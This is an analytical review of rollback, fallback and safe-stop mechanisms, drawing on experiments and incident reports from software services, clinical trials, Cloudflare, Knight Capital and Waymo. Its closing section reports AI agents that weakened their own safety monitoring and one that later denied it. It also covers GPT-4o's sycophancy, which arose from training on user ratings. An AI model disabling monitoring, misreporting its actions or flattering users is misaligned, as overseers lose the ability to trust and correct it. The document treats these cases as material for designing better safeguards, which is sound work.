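Software services give faster feedback than audits, because a failed or slow request is visible within seconds. In *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts*, Barot and Borkhatariya (2026) used this feedback to adjust the settings of Resilience4j, a library that protects Java services when a service they depend on fails. These settings control how often to retry a failed call, how many calls may run at once, and when a "circuit breaker" stops calls.

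Every minute, a learning program called AdaptR4j chose one of 30 combinations of settings. It received a reward of −2 if the slowest 1% of requests took longer than 500 milliseconds. Otherwise the reward was

1 − latency/500 − error rate/5% − a penalty for excess retries,

where latency is the time in milliseconds that 99% of requests stay within. In the final version the reward could not fall below −2.

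Two rules limited the damage. The program could not change the settings while the retry rate was more than twice the request rate. Like a hold, this rule can freeze the very settings that are causing the retries. The program also rolled back to the settings with the best record so far after three minutes with a reward below −1. Unlike a last safe policy, those settings had not been validated separately, so the rollback depended on how well the reward measured performance.

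In the first version of the experiment, the reward was badly wrong. In one test, AdaptR4j measured an error rate of 0.1%, but 94.5% of users' requests had failed. One cause was that the circuit breaker's threshold was set to 0.5, meaning 50%, but the library interpreted it as 0.5%, so the breaker cut off calls after the first error. The other cause was that the program measured only calls that got past the breaker. Rejected calls did not count as errors, and because they took almost no time, they made the service look fast. The program therefore rated the settings that rejected the most traffic as the best, and a rollback would have restored them.

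The shop could easily make this mistake. An agent that refuses every refund never pays one that breaks the rules, so a gate that audits only paid refunds would rate it as perfect and might choose it as the version to restore. Barot and Borkhatariya now compare the program's figures with the failures that users experience, read the live settings back after each change, and treat results that look too good as a bug until someone explains them. For the shop, the first check would mean auditing refused refunds as well as paid ones.

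After fixing the measurements, they tested four kinds of fault in which the service could, in principle, meet its objective. The table shows the share of requests that failed or took more than a second.

| Fault | Default settings, never changed | AdaptR4j, original design | AdaptR4j, restricted design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate delay and errors | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Severe delay and errors | 1.0% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
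| Many errors, no delay | 32.5% | 31.4% | 9.4% |
| Delay that comes and goes | 0.0% | 8.5% | 2.3% |

The original design had the freeze and the rollback, but users still did worse with it than with the default settings in three of the four cases. Of the 30 combinations, 16 let more than half of requests fail under at least one fault, and the program kept trying them. The restricted design removed combinations with strict circuit breakers, which left 14, and temporarily excluded any that had done badly. A much simpler learning program did about as well with the same 14. Limiting which combinations could run seems to have helped more than rolling back afterwards, although no test removed the rollback alone.

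The restricted design earned a higher reward than the default settings in all four cases because the default was too slow, but for two of the faults, more users' requests failed under the restricted design. Whether it is better than leaving the settings alone therefore depends on what the service's operators value. The evidence is limited to artificial faults on one laptop, with three runs of the restricted design per fault and one of each alternative. The researchers also chose the 14 combinations using the same faults on which they tested them.

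### ARBITER and the faulty release

Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, tested a clearer case for rollback, a faulty release on a system that had been working a minute earlier. ARBITER manages services on Kubernetes, a platform for running software across many machines. It works in a loop:

1. It collects request records, resource use and recent changes, and scores the quality of these signals.
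2. It compares each service with its objective, such as 99% of requests finishing within 300 milliseconds. It acts on the latest measurements rather than on a burn rate.
3. If there is a breach, it traces slow requests to find which service is responsible.
4. It proposes one of four actions: add a copy of the service, give it more processor time, move a copy off a busy machine, or restore the earlier software.
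5. A separate program checks the proposal against fixed limits. After approval, ARBITER carries it out.

If the slow service received new software within the past 240 seconds, ARBITER proposes a rollback to the old software.

The researchers released a faulty version of one service in a test social network. In five runs the new software wasted processor time, and in five it only waited. ARBITER restored the old version in all ten, about 80 seconds after the faulty release. The researchers compared it with Kubernetes' standard autoscaler, which adds copies of a service when its processors are busy. When the faulty software only waited, the autoscaler added no copies, and the service handled 183 requests a second, compared with 398 under ARBITER. When the fault wasted processor time, the autoscaler ran five copies of the faulty software and matched the rollback's throughput of 399.8 requests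 a second, so rolling back avoided the extra copies but did not increase throughput.

A script approved ARBITER's proposals during these runs, so the 80 seconds does not include the time a person would need to read one. ARBITER also has no monitor that checks afterwards whether a rollback worked. The test suits the rule well, because the fault was always a release and the breach always followed within minutes. If the shop had to wait ten days for labels, a rule that covers only the previous 240 seconds could not link bad refunds to the release that caused them.

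In another test, customers had delays at the front of the system, but the cause was an overloaded machine running a service further back. ARBITER acted on the right service in all five runs. Restoring an earlier version of the front service would not have fixed the delays.

ARBITER's treatment of poor telemetry is less developed. The quality score feeds into the ranking of possible causes, but Habibi and Leon-Garcia do not define it or test whether it improves decisions. The closest evidence is a test in which the latency monitor recorded nothing for 240 seconds while another program was using up the processor. ARBITER fell back on processor readings and gave the service more processor time after 16 seconds. The slowest 1% of requests still took at least 49.5 seconds, compared with 69 seconds without intervention. It's encouraging that a second signal allowed some response, but a refund agent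 that is paying strangers may use no more processor time than one that is working properly.

### From classifiers and services to agents

RAR supervised classifiers, while AdaptR4j and ARBITER managed ordinary software services. None of the three experiments rolled back a language-model agent, and none compared a rollback with stopping the system altogether. (Language models did choose actions for ARBITER in some tests, and all three that the researchers tried picked the rollback in each of ten recorded cases. But they were deciding about other software.)

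Rollback is easier in these settings. Researchers can score a classifier's old and new versions on identical cases, which is much harder with a refund agent's conversations. RAR's old model also stayed unchanged in storage during the canary, so restoring it didn't involve repairing memory or dealing with half-finished payments. These differences probably make rollback look better in the experiments than it would be at the shop. But agents can make much more serious mistakes than classifiers that lose one point per error, which would make a safeguard more valuable.

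The value of a canary also depends on how often new versions are bad. Suppose a good candidate would gain the shop $50 a day and a bad one would lose it $500, and a canary catches 80% of bad candidates but wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. Ignoring delays, the canary is worth having if more than about 2.4% of candidates are bad. RAR's retrained classifiers were usually improvements, so its canary had few bad candidates to catch.

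An updated agent may perform worse than the version it replaces. In *Position*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model writes new tools and instructions for another. They removed its components one at a time and tested it on 50 tasks in everyday apps. Removing the check on updates hurt performance most, because the system then adopted faulty tools, some with syntax errors. Even so, the agent did better with unchecked updates than with none. This is evidence for testing a candidate before release, which can find faulty tools without exposing customers to them, as a canary release would.

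In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast for small language models that a company retrains on its own records. Their system accepts a new model only if it gets no more than two previously correct answers wrong, and otherwise returns to the best earlier version. Performance held steady or improved in all seven test scenarios, while plain retraining on the same increasingly noisy records lowered it by up to 43 percentage points. But the system also filtered out bad training examples, and the experiment did not measure the two effects separately, so returning to an earlier version may have contributed little.

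## Field reports: systems that ran with a prepared fallback

Researchers choose the faults in experiments, but four teams have described live systems in which real faults, or a late approval, triggered a prepared response. Each team built the system it describes, and none compared it with a similar group that lacked the fallback. Their accounts are good evidence that a fault happened, that a particular response followed, and that the response had gaps its designers hadn't expected, but weak evidence that another response would have done worse. Companies whose fallbacks failed badly also have less reason to publish.

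### The toothbrushing trial

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each participant had a toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. Twice a day, before the participant's usual brushing time, a reinforcement-learning algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. It chose at random, with a probability that depended on the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the participant had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday it updated its policy using data from all participants.

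The team had to register the trial's design in advance, and improvised changes to the algorithm would have made the results hard to replicate. They therefore fixed three fallbacks beforehand:

1. If a phone cannot get the newest schedule of prompts, it follows the last one it received.
2. If the service cannot construct a schedule, it decides each prompt by the equivalent of a coin flip.
3. If data are missing or malformed, the service stores the record but leaves it out of the policy update.

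To make the first fallback possible, the service drew up a 70-day schedule every morning instead of deciding one prompt at a time. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024), it used current data for the first day. For the rest of the first two weeks, it used the latest known brushing average and assumed that the participant had not opened the app, because opening it would have fetched a newer schedule. After that, it made each decision at random with even odds. As a schedule aged, its decisions therefore depended less on outdated information about the participant.

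This design also largely avoids the problem Amazon raises with seldom-used fallbacks, because phones followed a stored schedule every day. An outage only made that schedule older than usual.

The table lists the failures. (The paper prints 2024 for some of the late-2023 dates, but the trial had ended by then.)

| Date | Failure | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Service could not read its database | 1 | Coin flips |
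| November 16–17, 2023 | Service went down | 23 each day | Last schedule on the phone |
| November 17, 2023 | Service could not read its database | 1 | Coin flips |
| November 25–30, 2023 | Service could not get app data | 1 | Data left out of the update |
| December 15–16, 2023 | Service could not get app data | 1 | Data left out of the update |
| January 24–25, 2024 | Service went down | 24 each day | Last schedule on the phone |
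| February 21, 2024 | Service could not read its database | 5 | Coin flips |

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, explain some of the failures. The app data first went missing because the trial had grown and the service was sending more requests than another component would accept. The second time, the data arrived malformed. The service crashed twice, and the developers restarted it. They never established why it lost contact with its database.

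The crashes affected 94 of about 5,530 participant-days, or 1.7%. Trella and colleagues call the fallbacks "a worthwhile investment" because without them the team would have had to change the algorithm during the trial. That is plausible, but they support it only by listing the times the fallbacks ran. They could have tested the trial without fallbacks in the simulation they built to judge a different design choice, where they ran each option 500 times, but they did not.

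The stakes were also low enough for a coin flip to replace the algorithm, since an unnecessary prompt about brushing is a small nuisance. A coin flip would not be an acceptable way for the shop to decide refunds.

### What the fallbacks did for the data

The coin flip also served to keep data usable from days when the algorithm failed. The trial was meant to measure whether prompts work, by comparing how people brushed after a prompt with how they brushed after none. This comparison needs some decisions of each kind, and the analysts need to know how likely each decision was. A fallback that always sent a prompt would have produced days with nothing to compare. A coin flip produces both kinds of decision, each with a known probability of 50%. The service also saved the probability behind each of its ordinary decisions.

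Leaving malformed records out of the updates protected the other participants, because the algorithm learned one policy from everyone's data and a corrupted record from one toothbrush could have changed everyone else's prompts. The team kept the excluded records and logged the time of each failure, the people affected and the fallback used, so that analysts could adjust for the failures later.

Even so, the trial lost the data from seven of its 79 participants because an engineering fault caused the data to be saved incorrectly. None of the three fallbacks covered this. Trella and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no obvious fallback when a system fails to save the data an analysis needs. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) still uses the trial's data to study the timing of prompts.

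The fallbacks also failed to trigger when a fault produced a valid-looking result. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, report that early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the component that collected its schedules had not waited long enough and had sent blank ones to some phones. Those phones did not fall back on their old schedules because they had received new ones, even though the new ones were blank. The developers fixed the fault the next business day.

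A similar mistake occurred in MiWaves, a related 30-day trial of an app for reducing cannabis use. The researchers removed some fraudulent participants on the first day but did not pass this change to the algorithm, which then gave some people decisions meant for others. The fallback worked well in a more obvious failure, when the computer once ran out of memory during the daily policy update. Because the software had not marked the update as successful, it restarted with the previous policy and completed the update the following day.

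The blank schedules are a reason for the shop to check the content of whatever the gate installs, because an empty list of forbidden actions may load without an error.

### When the last approved rule is the wrong one

MiWaves could return to its previous policy because nothing had happened to make that policy wrong. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a case in which events had made the previous policy wrong. The agent checks the identity of applicants for a consumer-credit product in the United States. It resolves about four in five cases the same day and passes the rest to staff, whereas the earlier process typically took two to three days.

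The agent looks up the company's identity-check rules in a document store. A person has to approve each new version before it enters the store, and the agent confirms that it is using the latest approved version. When the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, an automatic feed delivered the new document. Nobody had approved it yet, so the agent kept requiring the extra check.

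Internal auditors found the error, which the agent's monitoring had missed. A version check could hardly have caught it, since the old document was still the latest approved version. Applicants had to go through a check that the company no longer wanted, which Guda and colleagues say could raise concerns under consumer-protection law. They do not report how many people this affected or for how long.

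The old version was the wrong one to trust because the compliance team had already withdrawn it. Its approval showed only that somebody had once judged the rule suitable, not that it was still in force. The undelivered approval was for its replacement, which removed a check. If the new rule had added a check instead, keeping the old one would have been more dangerous, because the agent would have let through applicants it should have examined further.

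Guda and colleagues propose that the agent should first discard any rule outside the dates the compliance team set for it. If a replacement is waiting for approval, the agent should treat the current rule as doubtful and send affected cases to staff. This keeps the approval step, which protects against faulty documents, while preventing approval delays from determining what happens to applicants.

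The fix could add a lot of work for staff. Suppose the company has 100 cases a day, 20 of which normally go to staff, and a rule change affects half of the other 80. Staff would have to handle 60 cases a day until somebody approved the new document. That is tolerable for an afternoon but probably not for a month, so the company would also need a deadline for approvals.

Guda and colleagues include the fix in demonstration software that runs on synthetic data, but they do not report using it in the real system. Their account is also inconsistent. In one passage they blame the error on the wait for sign-off, and in another they describe the sign-off as a remedy the company introduced after the error. The case is still a convincing example of how an approved rule can be out of date, but it is poor evidence of how well either safeguard works.

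The staff also did not serve as a fallback for every applicant. The process required two working contact channels, such as a phone number and an email address, and about one in nine applicants had only one. These applicants never reached the agent or the reviewers. The company considered a separate route for them but decided it would cost too much.

### A gateway that keeps its last good configuration

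PayPal's developers and applications reach more than 100 language models through a gateway that checks who may use which model and how much they may spend. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues report in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) that the gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and handles millions of requests a day.

Several copies of the gateway run at once, and each regularly fetches a package containing the current rules and the list of models. If a new package fails to load, the copy keeps using the last good one. But if the first package at startup is invalid, the copy does not serve requests.

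A running copy can fall back on the valid rules that were in force a moment earlier, and stopping it would cut off its users because of one faulty edit. A copy that is starting up has no valid rules yet, so it could serve requests only by applying broken rules or none. Refusing to start is also less disruptive than stopping, because in a normal release PayPal starts new copies before it removes old ones, and customers can still use the old ones if the new ones fail.

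This protection can run out, because a copy that holds the good package only in memory may be unable to restart if it crashes after a bad update. Enough crashes would leave no gateway running. Saving the good package to disk would help, provided copies could not start from a package older than a set limit.

The gateway could also repeat the credit company's mistake. If an administrator withdraws someone's access to a model but the package containing that change fails to load, the person keeps access. Keeping the last good configuration makes sense when the new one is broken, but not when it preserves a permission that someone deliberately withdrew. PayPal's system shows administrators both the revision they saved and the one the gateway is enforcing, so they can at least see the problem. The shop could raise an alarm whenever the two differed for more than a few minutes and, as after a rollback,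 allow only what both revisions permit.

PayPal chose different defaults for other failures. The gateway rejects requests if the service that checks access is down, but lets them through if the metrics service is down. Billing records once depended on a queue that silently lost data when it was full or when a customer disconnected. The team moved them to the log that the network proxy writes for every request, so a proxy crash now loses at most a few seconds of buffered entries. A gate that relies on telemetry would benefit from the same change.

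The gateway is also a good example of a safe stop. It carries customers' voice calls, which can last 30 minutes. Before PayPal shuts down a copy of the gateway, it stops sending that copy new calls and allows up to an hour for the existing ones to end. Sasidharan and colleagues report more than ten releases during live calls without a dropped call. The shop could retire an agent this way after a minor fault, letting it finish its open conversations, but should not allow an hour for an agent that is paying strangers.

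The gateway's reported availability is 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year. This figure is weak evidence of how the gateway handles failed updates, because Sasidharan and colleagues do not report how often a copy kept an old package or refused to start, and their load tests did not include failed updates.

### When a healthy reading goes stale

An up-to-date configuration can still use old measurements. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (Sundar and Morabia, 2026) discusses this problem in a large online marketplace's system for sending login codes by text message. The marketplace uses several outside companies to deliver the messages. Engineers used to move traffic from the main provider to a backup when they diagnosed a fault. A new router now compares the providers' recent results and moves traffic automatically.

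The router reads these results from a stored copy so that logins still work when the data pipeline fails. The copy can show good results after updates stop, as the shop's audit figure can when the auditors are on leave. If the pipeline stalls when a provider's completion rate is 96%, and the provider then stops delivering codes, the copy still shows 96% and the router keeps using that provider.

Sundar and Morabia recommend timestamping measurements, having them expire, giving older ones less weight, and defining a safe default for when none are fresh. In their sample configuration, a provider is eligible only if its measurements are fresh or a safe default applies.

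The default matters because one pipeline may supply the figures for every provider, and if it stalls, all the figures expire together. A router that excluded every provider without fresh figures would then stop sending login codes, even if all the providers were working. Staying with the current provider briefly might be reasonable, as long as the router still responded to failed calls it could detect directly.

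Expiry also leaves the router unable to tell when a provider has recovered, because it collects few new measurements of a provider after moving traffic away. The marketplace therefore keeps sending that provider a small share of messages as a test. During one incident this share was 3%, and the router returned the rest of the traffic in stages.

Sundar and Morabia report results from four 15-minute periods. In the second, the old arrangement stayed in control and the new router only recorded what it would have done.

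| Period | Codes completed | Time within which 95% of requests finished | Retries | Traffic to main provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement | 91.99% | 380 ms | 370 | 100% |
| New router observing only | 92.10% | 375 ms | 370 | 100% |
| New router, normal conditions | 95.81% | 290 ms | 70 | 68.5% |
| New router, provider failing | 92.00% | 340 ms | 270 | 15% |

While its main provider was failing, the new system completed about as many codes as the old one had in an ordinary period. That is encouraging, but the comparison uses only four short periods, spread over about six weeks, that the company selected and anonymised. Providers or customers may have changed between them. The observation period offers a slightly better comparison, because the router recommended the backup in two recorded cases where the main provider then failed. It still can't show that the backup would have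 delivered those messages.

None of the four periods tested stale measurements, so Sundar and Morabia simulated them with 36,000 requests for each method. With stale measurements, 98.4% of requests succeeded with the new router and 98.1% with a simple circuit breaker, a difference of about 108 requests. The success rate was 94.0% with a router that always used the main provider. The circuit breaker probably did so well because it responds directly to failed calls and doesn't need the delayed data.

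In another simulation, older measurements made the router take 8.5 minutes instead of 4.5 to leave a failing provider, and made it switch back and forth. This confirms that stale data do harm, but Sundar and Morabia did not rerun the test with expiry switched off, so they did not measure how much expiry, their main remedy, helps.

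## Incident reports: stops and reversals that helped, came late or did harm

OpenAI, Anthropic, Cloudflare and Waymo have published accounts of faults that reached customers, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated an older fault at a trading firm. Most of these accounts give dates or times, so readers can work out what might have triggered a response and how long the response took.

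### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was sycophantic and that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

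Before release, the update's scores on stored test questions generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

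The A/B test was especially bad at detecting this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it also uses those ratings in its A/B tests. Learning to please people would therefore raise a model's score in the test. The shop would make the same mistake if it used customer satisfaction both to train its refund agent and to approve releases, since an agent that granted every refund would pass.

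OpenAI monitored the new version for two days. By Sunday, April 27, something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Users waited about three days for partial relief and about five for the full rollback.

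The usual triggers would not have worked because telemetry was arriving, no SLO covered flattery, and no single answer was bad enough to count as a critical policy event. The best time to intervene was before release, when the testers' doubts could have justified a hold. A hold would have caused little disruption because the existing version was still serving nearly everyone.

Once the update was out, rolling it back was a sound choice, because the trouble had started with a release and the earlier version had served the same users a few days before. The prompt change had been tested very little, but it was available at least a day sooner. OpenAI reports that the restored version gave more balanced answers, but it did not publish a measurement.

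### Three faults behind Claude's answers

In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Reported effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Anthropic corrected the routing from September 4 |
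| A misconfiguration corrupted the choice of words | August 25 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Rollback on September 2 |
| New code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the likeliest next word | August 25 or 26 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for other models | Rollback on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. On August 29, a routine change in how it spread requests across servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but the engineers did not immediately connect the jump to the change.

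Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations did not reproduce the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

Even a good evaluation would have missed the first fault if it averaged over all requests. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad, and misrouting raises this to 25% for the 0.8% of requests it affects. The overall rate then rises to only 5.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, Anthropic would need roughly 230,000 labelled answers from before the fault and 230,000 from after. If it compared the two kinds of server directly, about 40 answers from each would be enough. So a gate needs telemetry that records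 where each request ran as well as which model answered it.

Some users were also affected much more than average, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the request before. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Restoring an earlier model would not have corrected the routing. For the compiler bug, though, the old code was safer than anyone had realised. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it the following August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. This supports rolling back before the cause is known, since an old version may contain protections that nobody remembers. Anthropic also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce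 the fault there.

A target for answer quality, measured continuously on each type of server, might have triggered a response weeks earlier. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### Cloudflare's bad file and its kill switch

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a configuration file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes. On November 18, 2025, a change in database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries, which pushed it past a limit of 200 features (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

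Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, the software that handles incoming requests. The new version crashed on the oversized file and returned error pages, so in effect it failed closed. The old version kept traffic moving, as a system that fails open would, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked bots therefore blocked many real visitors, while those who did not use the score noticed nothing. Whether a default is open or closed depends on how the next program uses it. If the shop replaced a missing fraud score with zero, its agent might approve every refund, whereas replacing a missing trust score with zero might make it refuse them all.

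An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic. Engineers took two more hours to find the cause. At first only some parts of the database produced bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, also went down by coincidence.

By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the cause. At 14:24 they stopped the system from making new files, and by 14:30 they had distributed an old one and traffic was mostly normal. They had to stop new files first because a bad one could otherwise have replaced the good one within five minutes. The shop would have the same problem if a scheduled job rewrote its agent's prompt every night. Recovery also led to a backlog of login attempts that overwhelmed Cloudflare's customer dashboard from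 14:40 to 15:30.

On December 5, a kill switch, which is a control for quickly turning off a faulty rule, caused another outage. Cloudflare was enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so engineers disabled it with the kill switch. They had used the switch before, but never on this type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had been in the old proxy for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage affected about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes. Alerts led the company to declare an incident within three minutes, and all traffic was restored about a minute after engineers reversed the change.

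The old proxy did less damage than the new one in November, but it was the only one that failed in December. A gate that always chose the older version would have picked the better proxy in November but the failing one in December.

Both changes reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare already released software in stages and rolled it back automatically if measurements got worse, but its *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company had not done the same for configuration. It also describes how Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed for repairs. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff rehearsed using it in April 2026.

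Cloudflare's systems now reject a configuration they cannot read and keep using the last good one, which the company calls failing "stale". If no good one exists, each service fails open or closed depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service. Using the last good file first makes sense for bot detection, because a file from an hour ago is only slightly less accurate. In PayPal's gateway, the same approach could keep a withdrawn permission in force. Cloudflare's login service for business applications failed closed in November, which locked out most users who tried to log in but let nobody past without a check.

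Cloudflare reports that this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, because engineers designed it with those two faults in mind, but Cloudflare has not published results showing how well the new system handles unfamiliar faults.

### Knight Capital removes its new code

Knight Capital's trading losses on August 1, 2012, are the clearest case in which removing new code did harm. Knight, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The account of what happened comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

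Knight was adding code for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. A flag on special orders would activate the new code. The same flag had previously activated Power Peg, a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the rest of the function.

A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When flagged orders arrived on August 1, the seven updated servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders even after the customer orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced about 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

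While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. The flags kept arriving, and now they activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The old code had been harmless for nine years because nothing activated it. By August the orders had changed, and those carrying a flag activated it. A safe rollback would also have had to restore the old kind of order, or at least block the flagged ones.

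Disconnecting the router from the market would have been safer. It would have interrupted some customers' trading, but it would have stopped new trades from adding to the losses. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight also had enough information to act sooner. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the router and Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. The market opened at 9:30, and most of the unwanted shares then collected in an account with a $2 million limit that no program enforced. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. These positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so enforcing the limit automatically would have stopped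 the router in about one second.

Knight lacked a trigger like the cap on the shop's advertising agent. Such a trigger would not have required anyone to understand the fault. The firm had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

### Waymo's cautious stops

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that requests for confirmation created a backlog.

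Waymo (2026) gave its regulator a fuller timeline. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had few problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. At 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all the stops happened at dark lights, and some were due to general congestion.

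A stop can be within a single car's recoverable set and still be unsafe for a fleet. It is sensible for one car to wait for a remote assistant's answer, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help at the same time. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Suppose all 70 were available to San Francisco, each answer took 30 seconds, and each car drove for two minutes between requests. With 100 cars, an assistant could take almost every request immediately. With 800 cars, the assistants could answer only 140 requests a minute, so each car would spend about 3.7 minutes stationary for every two minutes of driving.

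The harm fell on people outside the cars. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, said at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was 40 minutes late, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Confused cars relied on remote workers, and getting help with a stuck car often meant phoning the same busy company. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote operations for such failures.

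The number of unanswered requests would have been a good trigger. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in them and a way to notify cars that a whole district has lost power, so that the cars send requests less often. An earlier suspension would have helped only if the cars had somewhere to go. Waymo told a city hearing that it had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

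Stopping a fleet of self-driving cars works better before they get stuck. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo suspended its San Francisco service at 4 am in November 2026, ahead of more storms, after its cars had contributed to traffic jams during flooding. Passengers had to find other transport, but cars kept in their depots could not block ambulances.

On March 31, 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis halted in traffic in Wuhan, China, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, attributes the stops to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud service. It also reports that other drivers hit some of the stationary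 cars and that one passenger was stuck for nearly two hours. If this account is right, the cars failed closed by stopping immediately when they lost the connection, but they did not reach a safe stop. A draft Chinese national standard would require cars to handle lost communications without remote help.

### When the agent causes the silence

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during routine coding work earlier that month. In the cases described above, the monitored systems had not interfered with their monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News story carried by The Pulse of NH, reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and then interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One later denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that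 this could be harmless over-persistence, but acknowledged that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It did not rate the two incidents among its most severe, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

The two incidents mean that a gate should treat the agent as one possible cause when telemetry stops, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

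The likely cause of a logging failure depends on which logs stop. Suppose the shop runs several agents and, of every 50 logging failures, 49 come from ordinary faults and one comes from an agent interfering with its monitoring. Suppose too that only a tenth of ordinary faults stop just one agent's log, while an agent that interferes stops only its own. If every log stops at once, the logging service is almost certainly to blame. If one agent's log stops while the others continue, the odds that this agent caused it are 1 to 4.9, a probability of about 17%. That is high enough for the shop to withdraw the agent's refund tool immediately while staff investigate.

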